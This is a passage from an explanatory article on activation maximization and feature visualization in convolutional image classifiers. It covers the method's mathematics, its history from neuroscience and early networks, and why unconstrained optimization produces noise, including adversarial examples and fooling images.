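# Activation maximization and the development of feature visualization for convolutional networks

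## Convolutional networks and the search for a unit's preferred image

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network by searching for an input image that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A person can then look at the image and judge what that part detects. Researchers apply the method mainly to convolutional networks, the design behind most image recognition in the 2010s. It belongs to feature visualization, the wider practice of making images that show what some part of a network responds to. Feature visualization differs from attribution, which tries to identify the parts of a given image that caused a response. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, draws this distinction and notes that the literature has sometimes called attribution "feature visualization".

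On networks trained with photographs, the search on its own tends to produce something like colored static, and most of the research between 2009 and 2017 concerned what to add to it.

### A small convolutional network

A convolutional network turns an image into class scores through a stack of layers, each computing its numbers from the layer below. A network small enough to follow by hand might take an 8 × 8-pixel grayscale image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and classify it as either "upright stripes" or "level stripes".

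Its first layer performs a convolution. A kernel, or filter, is a small grid of learned numbers (weights), here 3 × 3. It slides across the image, and at each stop the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. Suppose training has left −1 in the kernel's left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The sum is 3 over a patch whose columns have the values 0, 0 and 1 (an edge from dark to bright), 0 over a uniform patch, and −3 over the mirror image of the edge. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between stops. For an image $i$ pixels wide, a kernel $k$ pixels wide and a stride $s$, with no border added, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the output width as $\lfloor (i-k)/s \rfloor + 1$. A stride of 1 therefore yields a 6 × 6 grid of sums.

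The same nine weights produce all 36 numbers in the grid, which together form a channel. Each number is a unit, and its value for a given image is the unit's activation. A second kernel, tuned to horizontal edges, produces a second channel. For color images, each kernel has a separate slice of weights for red, green and blue. In deeper layers, each kernel has one slice for every channel in the layer below.

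The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the mirrored edge now gives 0. Max pooling divides each 6 × 6 grid into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each. That leaves 3 × 3 numbers per channel, and an edge can often shift by a pixel without changing them.

The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field: 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 4 × 4 after pooling. The last layer weighs and sums all 18 remaining numbers, once for each class, so its receptive field is the whole image. Its two outputs are the logits, raw class scores that can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

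$$s_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

Logits of 2 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The networks in the literature have the same parts, but many more of them. Nearly all the relevant ones were trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and brought convolutional networks into general use; CaffeNet is a close copy. The VGG networks came from Oxford and GoogLeNet from Google. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) lists the receptive fields of several of these networks. In AlexNet, the receptive field grows from 11 pixels across in the first convolutional layer to 163 in the fifth, where the fields of neighboring units are centered 16 pixels apart. The 16-layer VGG network has kernels of only 3 × 3,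 and its receptive field grows from 3 pixels across to 196 over thirteen convolutional layers.

### One step of the search

The small network consists of multiplications, sums and choices of the larger number, so calculus gives the rate at which any unit's activation changes as a particular pixel gets brighter. The rates for all pixels form the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which has the same height and width as the image. For the vertical-edge unit, when the sum is positive, the gradient is the kernel laid over the unit's patch, with zeros everywhere else. When the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient is zero. For deeper units, the computer applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the unit back to the pixels. This procedure is called backpropagation. At a max-pooling layer, the gradient passes back only through the unit that supplied the maximum.

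Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write one step of the search as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ the activation, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\epsilon$ a small step size. This is gradient ascent. Take a patch with a faint edge, its columns at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The vertical-edge unit has an activation of 0.6. One step with $\epsilon = 0.1$ moves the columns to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and doubles the activation to 1.2; the next step brings it to 1.8. Nothing in the rule ever halts this, which is why even the barest versions of the method limit the pixel values or the overall size of the image.

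Training relies on the same calculus with the roles exchanged. There the images stay fixed and the weights move, down the gradient of an error $L$ that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_t}$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. In activation maximization the weights stay frozen and only the pixels change, so the search teaches the network nothing. It usually begins from random pixels and ends after a set number of steps (300 in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments) or once the activation passes some threshold. In a deep network the activation has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one lies uphill from its starting image. It carries no guarantee of finding the highest.

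### What the search can maximize

The quantity $a$ need not be a single unit. The common choices are these:

- One unit, meaning one channel at one position. Only the pixels in its receptive field change.
- A whole channel, added up over all positions. The pattern that drives the kernel then tends to recur across the image. *Feature Visualization* used this objective for most of its pictures.
- A class logit, for an image of what raises the score for, say, "goose".
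- A class probability, taken after the softmax.

It is also possible to maximize an entire layer at once, as the DeepDream images of 2015 did.

A class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. In the small network, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to −3 and the first stays at 2, the probability rises to 0.993, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing logits produces better-looking images than maximizing probabilities. The standard explanation it gives is that optimization can raise the probability by lowering the other logits. It also considers the possibility that the softmax is simply hard to optimize through. The known remedy for that difficulty is an equivalent objective with better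 numerical behavior, but it brought no visible improvement, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

Maximizing the softmax probability still has an advantage over maximizing the logit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimized for the logit of "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" output too, and may even excite it more. Such an image shows what hartebeests and impalas have in common. Maximizing the probability penalizes this overlap and favors features specific to the hartebeest class. The choice depends on whether the investigator wants to know what excites a unit or what distinguishes it from the others in its layer.

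### Spatial frequency and image priors

The spatial frequency of an image of vertical black and white stripes is the number of dark-and-light cycles that fit into a given width. In an 8-pixel-wide image, stripes four pixels wide make one cycle, and stripes one pixel wide make four, the most that a grid of that width can hold. Any image is a sum of such patterns, with smooth waves in place of hard stripes, in many frequencies, directions and strengths. An image of a clear sky consists almost entirely of low frequencies, while fur and sharp outlines require high ones. In most photographs, low frequencies account for most of the contrast because neighboring pixels usually show the same surface.

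Units respond to different frequencies. The vertical-edge kernel gives exactly 0 on one-pixel stripes, because the left and right columns of its patch always match, but reaches 3 on two-pixel stripes wherever dark changes to bright. A kernel with −1, 2 and −1 in its columns responds more strongly to the narrower stripes, reaching 6 on one-pixel stripes and 3 on two-pixel stripes. Gradient ascent on a unit of this second kind would draw a line one pixel wide, a high-frequency pattern that accurately shows what drives the unit.

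An image prior is an assumption about which images are plausible. It may be a rule written by a person, such as "neighboring pixels should be similar", or a model learned from photographs. A regularizer applies the prior during the search. The simplest kind is a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image becomes less plausible, so the search maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue for priors on the grounds that people run these networks on natural images and have comparatively little interest in how they behave on anything else. They add that training leaves a classifier's behavior essentially unspecified outside natural images. On that view, the prior only restricts the search to images for which it makes sense to ask what a unit prefers.

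### Precursors in neuroscience and in small networks

Neuroscientists were looking for cells' preferred stimuli long before anyone could search for a unit's preferred image by differentiating a network. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats while they projected small spots of light and dark onto the retina. For about a month the cells hardly reacted. Then, as Hubel (1981) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector when "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

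Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 cortical cells. They classed 233 as "simple". The receptive fields of these cells had excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, much like the columns of the edge kernel above, and a map of the strips was enough to predict the best stimulus. Turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with spots did not predict their behavior. For one complex cell, round spots of every size failed, and Hubel and Wiesel found a horizontal slit that worked "by trial and error with many shapes of stimulus", a method that can find only stimuli the experimenter thinks to try or shows by accident.

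Artificial networks removed that limit because their gradients are available. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, trained a toy network to pronounce seven short words such as "can" and "war", then fixed the weights and searched for letters that would produce a given phoneme. The procedure adjusted the activations of the input letters, typically over 50 steps, until the network's output matched the target. Fed one phoneme after another, it settled on the right vowel every time once the sounds had removed the ambiguity. Williams noted that the problem generally has more than one solution. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, arrived at the method independently and developed it for any continuous multilayer network. They also found that the solution is not unique and depends on where the search starts. In a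 1992 Usenet post on the history of the idea, Linden mentioned experiments with handwritten digits and observed that inversion easily produces counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes, and that a person could label these and add them to the training set.

Inversion aims at a specified output, whereas activation maximization pushes one number as high as it will go. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, took up the second problem for functions simple enough to solve almost exactly. Their model cells computed

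$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\mathsf T} H x + f^{\mathsf T} x + c$$

where $x$ is a patch of 16 × 16 pixels and learning on moving views of natural images had set $H$, $f$ and $c$. A quadratic function of this kind can grow without bound, so they fixed the length of $x$ at the average length of the training patches and looked for the best patch of that length. In almost all cases it was a small, soft-edged grating, which agrees with recordings from the visual cortex. The setting helped, though. Berkes and Wiskott had first reduced the 256 pixels to the 50 patterns along which natural patches vary most, so their functions could not respond to anything outside those patterns. In effect an image prior was already in place.

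They also warned that if the optimal stimulus lies in a region that real inputs rarely reach, other stimuli may drive the cell far more often and describe it better. A response far outside the cell's normal range is a sign of this problem. The optimum can then be "an atypical, artificial input", though in practice they found optimal stimuli extremely informative.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues named activation maximization in 2009, in work on networks trained largely with handwritten digits. In deep networks trained on photographs, the plain search usually fails to produce a recognizable image. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from CaffeNet, in which gradient ascent on the "bell pepper" output starts from random pixels. The output rises and the network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a high-frequency pattern.

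A prior can make such a picture readable, but it can also falsify the result. A smoothness rule would have blurred the one-pixel line that correctly describes the −1, 2, −1 unit, and a model trained on photographs of peppers could add a stalk and a highlight that the network never responded to. An investigator therefore has to work out which priors the search can include without misrepresenting the unit's response.

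## Maximizing a unit with only a limit on image size

The most cautious prior adds almost nothing. The search fixes only the image's overall size, so that the activation cannot grow without limit. This approach is attractive because it uses no photographs and no rule about what images should look like, so whatever appears in the picture must come from the network's weights or the search procedure.

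Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximization in this form in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Activation maximization searches over all possible images to produce a single picture of that pattern. The more obvious method is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those with the highest activations, but someone then has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each image is responsible for the activation. Activation maximization requires only that the network have gradients, so it applies to almost any architecture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method in nearly the same words.

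### The objective and the linear case

Erhan and colleagues look for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ stands for the network's fixed weights, and $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The constant $\rho$ is the permitted size. Their units pass a weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and they maximize the sum before the squeeze. The sigmoid would not change which image wins, but it is almost flat at high values, where its gradient fades.

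For a unit in the first layer this sum is a linear function of the pixels, and the best image is a scaled copy of the unit's own filter. Take a unit that sees three pixels through the weights $w = (2, -1, 2)$, and fix the norm of the image at 1. Its activation, leaving out any constant bias, is

$$w \cdot x = \|w\| \, \|x\| \cos\varphi = 3\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the weights, each drawn as an arrow in three dimensions. The activation peaks at 3 when the arrows point the same way, which gives $x^* = (2/3, -1/3, 2/3)$. An image with only the first pixel lit has the same norm and reaches 2. Three equal pixels reach 1.73.

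Gradient ascent reaches the maximum quickly. Starting from (0, 1, 0), where the activation is −1, adding 0.5 times the weights gives (1, 0.5, 1). Rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and an activation of 2.33, and another step raises it to 2.89. The middle pixel ends up negative, which is impossible in a real image with values from 0 to 1. Erhan and colleagues accepted such values because forcing pixels into the normal range gave worse results on handwritten digits, and because they wanted something that looked more like a filter than a photograph.

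The linear case is a useful check because the method's answer can be compared directly with the weights. Deeper units have no single filter to compare against, and their best stimulus can depend on the norm chosen. In the quadratic model cells of Berkes and Wiskott, for example, the linear term $f$ dominates at a very small norm, so the best stimulus looks like $f$. At a very large norm the quadratic term dominates, and the best stimulus is the pattern that maximizes that term alone. Like Berkes and Wiskott, Erhan and colleagues set the norm to its average over the dataset, which is the only information the search takes from real images.

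A fixed norm also slightly biases the result. Berkes and Wiskott point out that a grating spread over a larger area has to be fainter to keep the same norm, whereas an experimenter who fixes the contrast can enlarge it indefinitely. The two limits can therefore produce different optimal stimuli for the same cell.

### Digits and small natural patches

Erhan and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of non-convolutional network, both of which had three hidden layers and learned from unlabelled images. A deep belief net is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, simple probabilistic models that each learn the statistics of the layer below. It can also generate images. A stacked denoising autoencoder also learns layer by layer, but each layer is trained to restore an input in which some values have been randomly corrupted.

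The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, made by stretching and bending digits from the standard MNIST collection, and 100,000 patches of natural images measuring 12 × 12 pixels. The patches were whitened, meaning they were filtered to even out the strengths of their spatial frequencies. Each search started from random pixel values between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to the average norm after every step, and ended when the activation had almost stopped rising.

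Because a deep unit's activation can have many separate peaks, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts per unit. Most runs for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units' activations have something close to a single peak. They then showed each optimized pattern to the other units in the layer. The patterns mostly excited the units they had been made for, so the search had not just found an image that excites every unit.

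The images looked plausible. For networks trained on digits, the images for some third-layer units resembled digits. For networks trained on natural patches, they showed gratings for second-layer units of the deep belief net and corners for units in the second and third layers of the autoencoder. The deep belief net's first-layer filters for natural patches looked poor, and Erhan and colleagues remarked that they might have dismissed the model on that evidence. Its second layer, however, contained well-formed edge and grating detectors, which showed the value of looking beyond the first layer.

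They compared these pictures with the output of two other techniques. One, which they also introduced, works only for the deep belief net. It fixes the chosen unit at 1, lets the top two layers influence each other at random, and passes the result down to the pixels to generate an image. Repeating this gives a set of samples and an average. Bayes' rule connects the samples to the maximization:

$$p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)\; p(h_{ij}=1)}{p(x)}$$

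Activation maximization looks for the $x$ that makes the left side largest. If nearly all the images the model generates with the unit switched on are close to one image, both techniques find that image. Otherwise their results can differ, because the right side divides by $p(x)$, the probability of the image under the model. A very improbable image can therefore maximize the left side if it is much more probable when the unit is on. In the experiments, the samples looked like whole digits or real patches, while the optimized images looked more like parts. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since every sample also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it.

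The other technique came from earlier work by Honglak Lee and colleagues, who pictured a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters most strongly connected to it. This is close to taking one gradient step. For a second-layer unit with weights $v$ over a first layer with weights $W$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^{\mathsf T}\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(Wx)\big)\, W$$

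where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid at each first-layer unit. While none of those units is near its limits, the slopes are similar and the gradient points roughly along $v^{\mathsf T}W$, the weighted sum of filters. Activation maximization takes many such steps and recalculates the slopes each time, so it takes account of the nonlinearity that the sum ignores. On digits the weighted sum seemed to recover only parts of the features that activation maximization found, and the optimized images were sharper. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure for the comparison and relied on visual judgment.

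In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio, Courville and colleagues (2010) again found, this time in later work on digits, that most starting points led to nearly the same image. In a deep belief net, first-layer units detected strokes, second-layer units parts of digits, and third-layer units whole digits. They conceded that one image per unit "does not do justice" to a nonlinear feature, because it leaves out other patterns that excite the unit. Agreement between starts does not remove this problem. Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random images often end in similar pictures even for units known to respond to several kinds of input, such as a face unit in CaffeNet that responds to both people and lions.

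In the 2010 experiments, the pictures for the second and third layers were much harder to interpret when networks were trained only with labels, without the unsupervised stage. This was another difficulty because the method was later applied mainly to ImageNet classifiers, which were trained with labels from the start.

On larger natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single answer, and the average of the generated samples was no longer meaningful. Erhan and colleagues suspected that both techniques had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and that expecting one simple picture of a higher-layer unit was perhaps unrealistic for larger images. They hoped that convolutional networks would allow good visualizations even with large inputs.

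### Face and cat units in a network without labels

The best-known pictures from the bare method came from a much larger network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which images contained them. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion weights on 10 million frames of 200 × 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The units had small receptive fields, but units at different positions did not share weights, so this network was not convolutional either.

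Because the network was trained without labels, nothing in it indicates which unit, if any, responds to faces. Le and colleagues looked for one with a test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces and the rest random objects from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, classified an image as a face if the activation exceeded the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. When they removed frames with detectable faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Using the same procedure with other test sets, they found a unit that detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with 76.7%, compared with 67–68% for linear filters.

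To find which images activated the face unit most strongly, Le and colleagues first collected the 48 test images with the highest activations. Then they searched for the image of norm 1 that maximized the unit's output, rescaling the image after each step. The search produced a picture of a face, and similar searches for the other two units produced a cat's face and a human body. Le and colleagues regarded the two methods as complementary, since the top test images may reflect noise and the search may stop at a local maximum.

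The optimized picture is stronger evidence than the top 48 test images. More than a third of the test images were faces, so a fairly weak preference could have filled the top 48 with them, whereas the search did not choose from existing images. However, Le and colleagues had picked the unit from the whole network for its ability to separate faces from other objects, and they expected to see a face-like picture. The unit's accuracy was 81.7%, so a picture of a face also leaves much of its activity unexplained. A single picture cannot show the property they emphasized most, that the unit kept responding when a face was shifted, resized or turned to the side.

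### Class images from an ImageNet network

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. Such a network has one output for each labelled class, so the search for the right unit disappears. Theirs resembled AlexNet, with somewhat narrower layers, and its first guess was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. For a class $c$ with logit $S_c$, they looked for

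$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

An L2 penalty can replace the fixed norm. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values from the unit's activation, where $\lambda$ is a constant. For the three-pixel unit, the maximizing image is $w/(2\lambda)$, which is (2, −1, 2) for $\lambda = 0.5$ and half of that for $\lambda = 1$. The pattern is still the filter, and $\lambda$ only sets its contrast. In a deep network, the image grows until further growth would increase the penalty more than the logit.

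Simonyan and colleagues had trained the network on photographs after subtracting the average training image from each. They started each search from an image of zeros, which represents that average, and added the average back at the end to display the result. Starting from zeros made the procedure simple and repeatable, but it couldn't show whether different starting points led to the same image, which Erhan and colleagues had checked with nine random starts.

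The resulting class images contained recognizable parts of the right objects, such as the dog faces, fox ears and cup handles listed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). The network had a thousand classes and took large color photographs as input, so this was an advance on digits and 12-pixel patches, and it confirmed part of what Erhan and colleagues had hoped for. But the parts did not form a picture of a single animal or cup. Simonyan and colleagues observed that one image captured several aspects of a class's appearance, and features such as a fox's ears recurred across the image.

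### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues maximized logits for what became the standard reason, that a search can raise a probability by suppressing the other classes. They also tried probabilities, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation. The gradient shows how this explanation and its rival, a softmax that is hard to optimize through, could both be true. For the probability $s_c$ of class $c$,

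$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} = s_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

The sum inside the brackets pushes down the scores of other classes, the effect cited in the standard explanation. The factor $s_c$ outside the brackets causes the optimization problem, because it scales the whole gradient. If a blank image gives each of 1,000 classes about the same probability, $s_c$ is about 0.001, and the gradient starts out a thousand times smaller than it would be without it.

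*Feature Visualization* reported that maximizing the logarithm of the probability did not help, but it gave only an informal impression, with no measurements. Taking the logarithm removes the factor and leaves the brackets as they are. The brackets shrink toward zero as $s_c$ approaches 1, so once the network is nearly certain of the class, neither the probability nor its logarithm provides much gradient for developing the image further, whereas a logit can keep rising. That could contribute to the difference in quality even if the search never suppressed a rival class.

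*DAM* (2024) compared all three choices for a classifier of 3D objects, using a diffusion model, a kind of learned image generator, to keep the results plausible. The logarithm did best on a measure of how representative and varied the results were, scoring 1.78 against 1.13 for the plain probability, where the minimum is 1. Logits also scored close to the minimum. For "airplane", logits produced shapes with more stray points, and probabilities produced malformed shapes. But only 61.5% of searches using the logarithm succeeded, compared with 99.7% for the probability.

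This reverses Simonyan and colleagues' preference for logits, but under very different conditions. *Feature Visualization* had already noted that a strong generative prior fixes the problem with maximizing probabilities, whatever its cause, and can make them a principled objective. The advantage of logits is best established for searches over pixels with weak priors, the setting Simonyan and colleagues used.

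### Where a size limit falls short

On large photographs, this method produces features of a class but does not assemble them. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the typical result of an L2 penalty as a mostly gray image with a few edges and patches of color at strategic locations. The penalty causes the gray because it pulls every pixel toward zero except where the network's gradient counteracts it.

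An image can be unrecognizable even when the network classifies it with high confidence. Simonyan and colleagues had not reported how confident their network was. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* repeated their experiment and continued until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognizable, and the paper counts them among its fooling images. The repeated experiment maximized probabilities instead of logits, which may have made the images worse. Regularization made them easier to recognize and slightly lowered the confidence.

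The scattered parts have at least two possible causes. An image made for "bell pepper" may contain several fragments of pepper but no whole one, and Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local signs such as shiny green skin. They also suggest that the search could be responsible, since it changes pixels individually and can add another patch of shiny skin more easily than it can coordinate changes across the whole image. Images made with only a size limit do not show which explanation is right.

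Even images of digits can look poor under an L2 penalty. Montavon and colleagues compared the penalty with two learned priors on a small MNIST classifier. To help the penalty, they measured size from each digit's average image instead of from zero. All three methods produced images that the classifier labeled with full certainty, but only the learned priors gave sharp, realistic digits. They still saw a use for weak priors in checking a network for faults, because a prior that follows the data too closely can hide the strange inputs that the network wrongly accepts.

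This approach is limited because the norm does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. Randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels makes it unrecognizable but leaves its norm unchanged. A fixed norm or an L2 penalty therefore does not favor a smooth outline over fine static with the same norm, so the search produces static whenever static raises the activation more.

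## Why unconstrained optimization produces noise

A limit on image size allows static, but it does not explain why static raises a unit's activation faster than smooth changes of the same size. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which optimizes images to represent concepts such as "car" and "horse", reports that the plain search still often produces high-frequency artifacts.

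Researchers have proposed four main causes of the noise, and more than one can be true. Training may not constrain how a classifier responds to images unlike photographs. If the network is nearly linear, thousands of tiny pixel changes may add up to a large change in activation. Strides and pooling may create a grid pattern in the gradient. What looks like noise may also contain real clues that are present in photographs but that people do not notice.

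### Adversarial examples and fooling images

The failure first drew wide attention in searches that began from photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced adversarial examples: inputs that an optimizer has changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the label:

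$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label for an image and $m$ is the number of pixel values. For a deep network, the problem cannot be solved exactly in practice, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the label $l$. Apart from the penalty for changing the photograph, this is close to activation maximization for the class $l$.

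They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, the typical change per pixel value, averaged over 64 photographs, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise has much less effect. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet 51% still received the right label. Optimized changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

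The changes also fooled networks that had not been used to find them. A digit network with hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, but it made no errors on images with larger random noise. Adversarial examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they cannot all be due to chance features of one network's training.

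Unlike an adversarial example, which still looks like the original photograph, a fooling image doesn't start from a photograph and may be unrecognizable. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes three ways to make one. The quickest is gradient ascent on a class probability, which reached 99.99%. The other two use evolution and need no gradient. A program keeps the best image so far for each class, mutates one at random, and replaces the current best for any class in which the mutant scores higher. The direct version mutates pixel values individually, while the indirect version mutates a small network that computes each pixel's color from its coordinates, which favors symmetry and repetition.

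On digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct version reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although its static exceeded 99% for 45 classes. The indirect version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. Mutating pixels at random is therefore a slow way to fool an ImageNet classifier, and following the gradient is much faster.

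The indirectly evolved images often contained a distinctive feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Many repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. A second ImageNet network, identical except for its random initial weights, gave the same label to about 64% of the images. The figure was about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. This suggests that the search exploits some properties shared by many networks as well as some specific to one.

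Retraining a network with its fooling images labeled as such failed on digits but helped on ImageNet. For digits, the experimenters added the latest fooling images to an eleventh class after each round and trained a new network, but evolution still produced images that fooled the fifteenth network with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network had apparently learned to recognize the style of the indirect encoding, because it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from a website that uses the same encoding into the "fooling" class. The ImageNet result therefore provides little evidence about the static that gradient ascent produces.

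### Unchecked behavior away from photographs

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* attributes the failure mainly to what classifiers learn. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$, and is trained only on photographs. But it divides the whole space of possible images into classes, and the region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of lions. The model can label an image deep inside that region "lion" with near certainty even if the image does not resemble a lion. A generative model would also estimate $p(X)$, the probability of the image itself, and could discount the label when that probability is low.

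Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large these regions are. They started from random pixels, climbed the gradient of a class's log-probability, and stopped when the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this many times per class and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

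$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. Two directions with equal variance give $d = 2$; if one of them has no variance, $d = 1$. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, the images for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10. On ImageNet the figures were over 130,000 of 150,528 for the network's images and roughly 20 for photographs.

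This gap comes partly from the starting points, because independent random images already differ from one another in every direction and the search stops as soon as it succeeds. But the short search also shows that almost any image of static needs only small changes before the network confidently classifies it as a cat.

Even on the photographs, a network's gradient is less constrained than its accuracy suggests. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. This is possible because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of 7 and 5 give 0.88 and 0.12, just as 2 and 0 do. If the added quantity varies with the image, as the strength of some pattern of static might, each logit's gradient changes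 but the classifier's answers don't. A search that maximizes a logit would follow the new gradient.

Lack of constraint explains why meaningless images can score highly, but not why gradient ascent produces fine static rather than large smooth blobs, since training photographs don't rule out blobs any more than they rule out static. Learning about the images themselves doesn't guarantee protection either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested a generative model that classified digits with an error rate of 0.88%, which rose to 97.5% on adversarial examples.

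### Linearity and the sum of small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause is simpler: networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, and images have a great many pixels. Take a linear unit with weights $w$ and change its input by $\eta$. The activation changes by $w \cdot \eta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The activation then rises by

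$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit $\epsilon$ stays the same as the image gets larger, but the total effect grows with $n$.

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value moves by one brightness step, 1/255, each change contributes only about 0.00004 to the activation, but together they add 5.9. If this unit is a logit and the other logits do not change, a class that started at a probability of 0.1% rises to about 27%. Two brightness steps raise it to about 99%. On the 8 × 8 grayscale image of the small network above, one step would add only 0.0025 to the activation.

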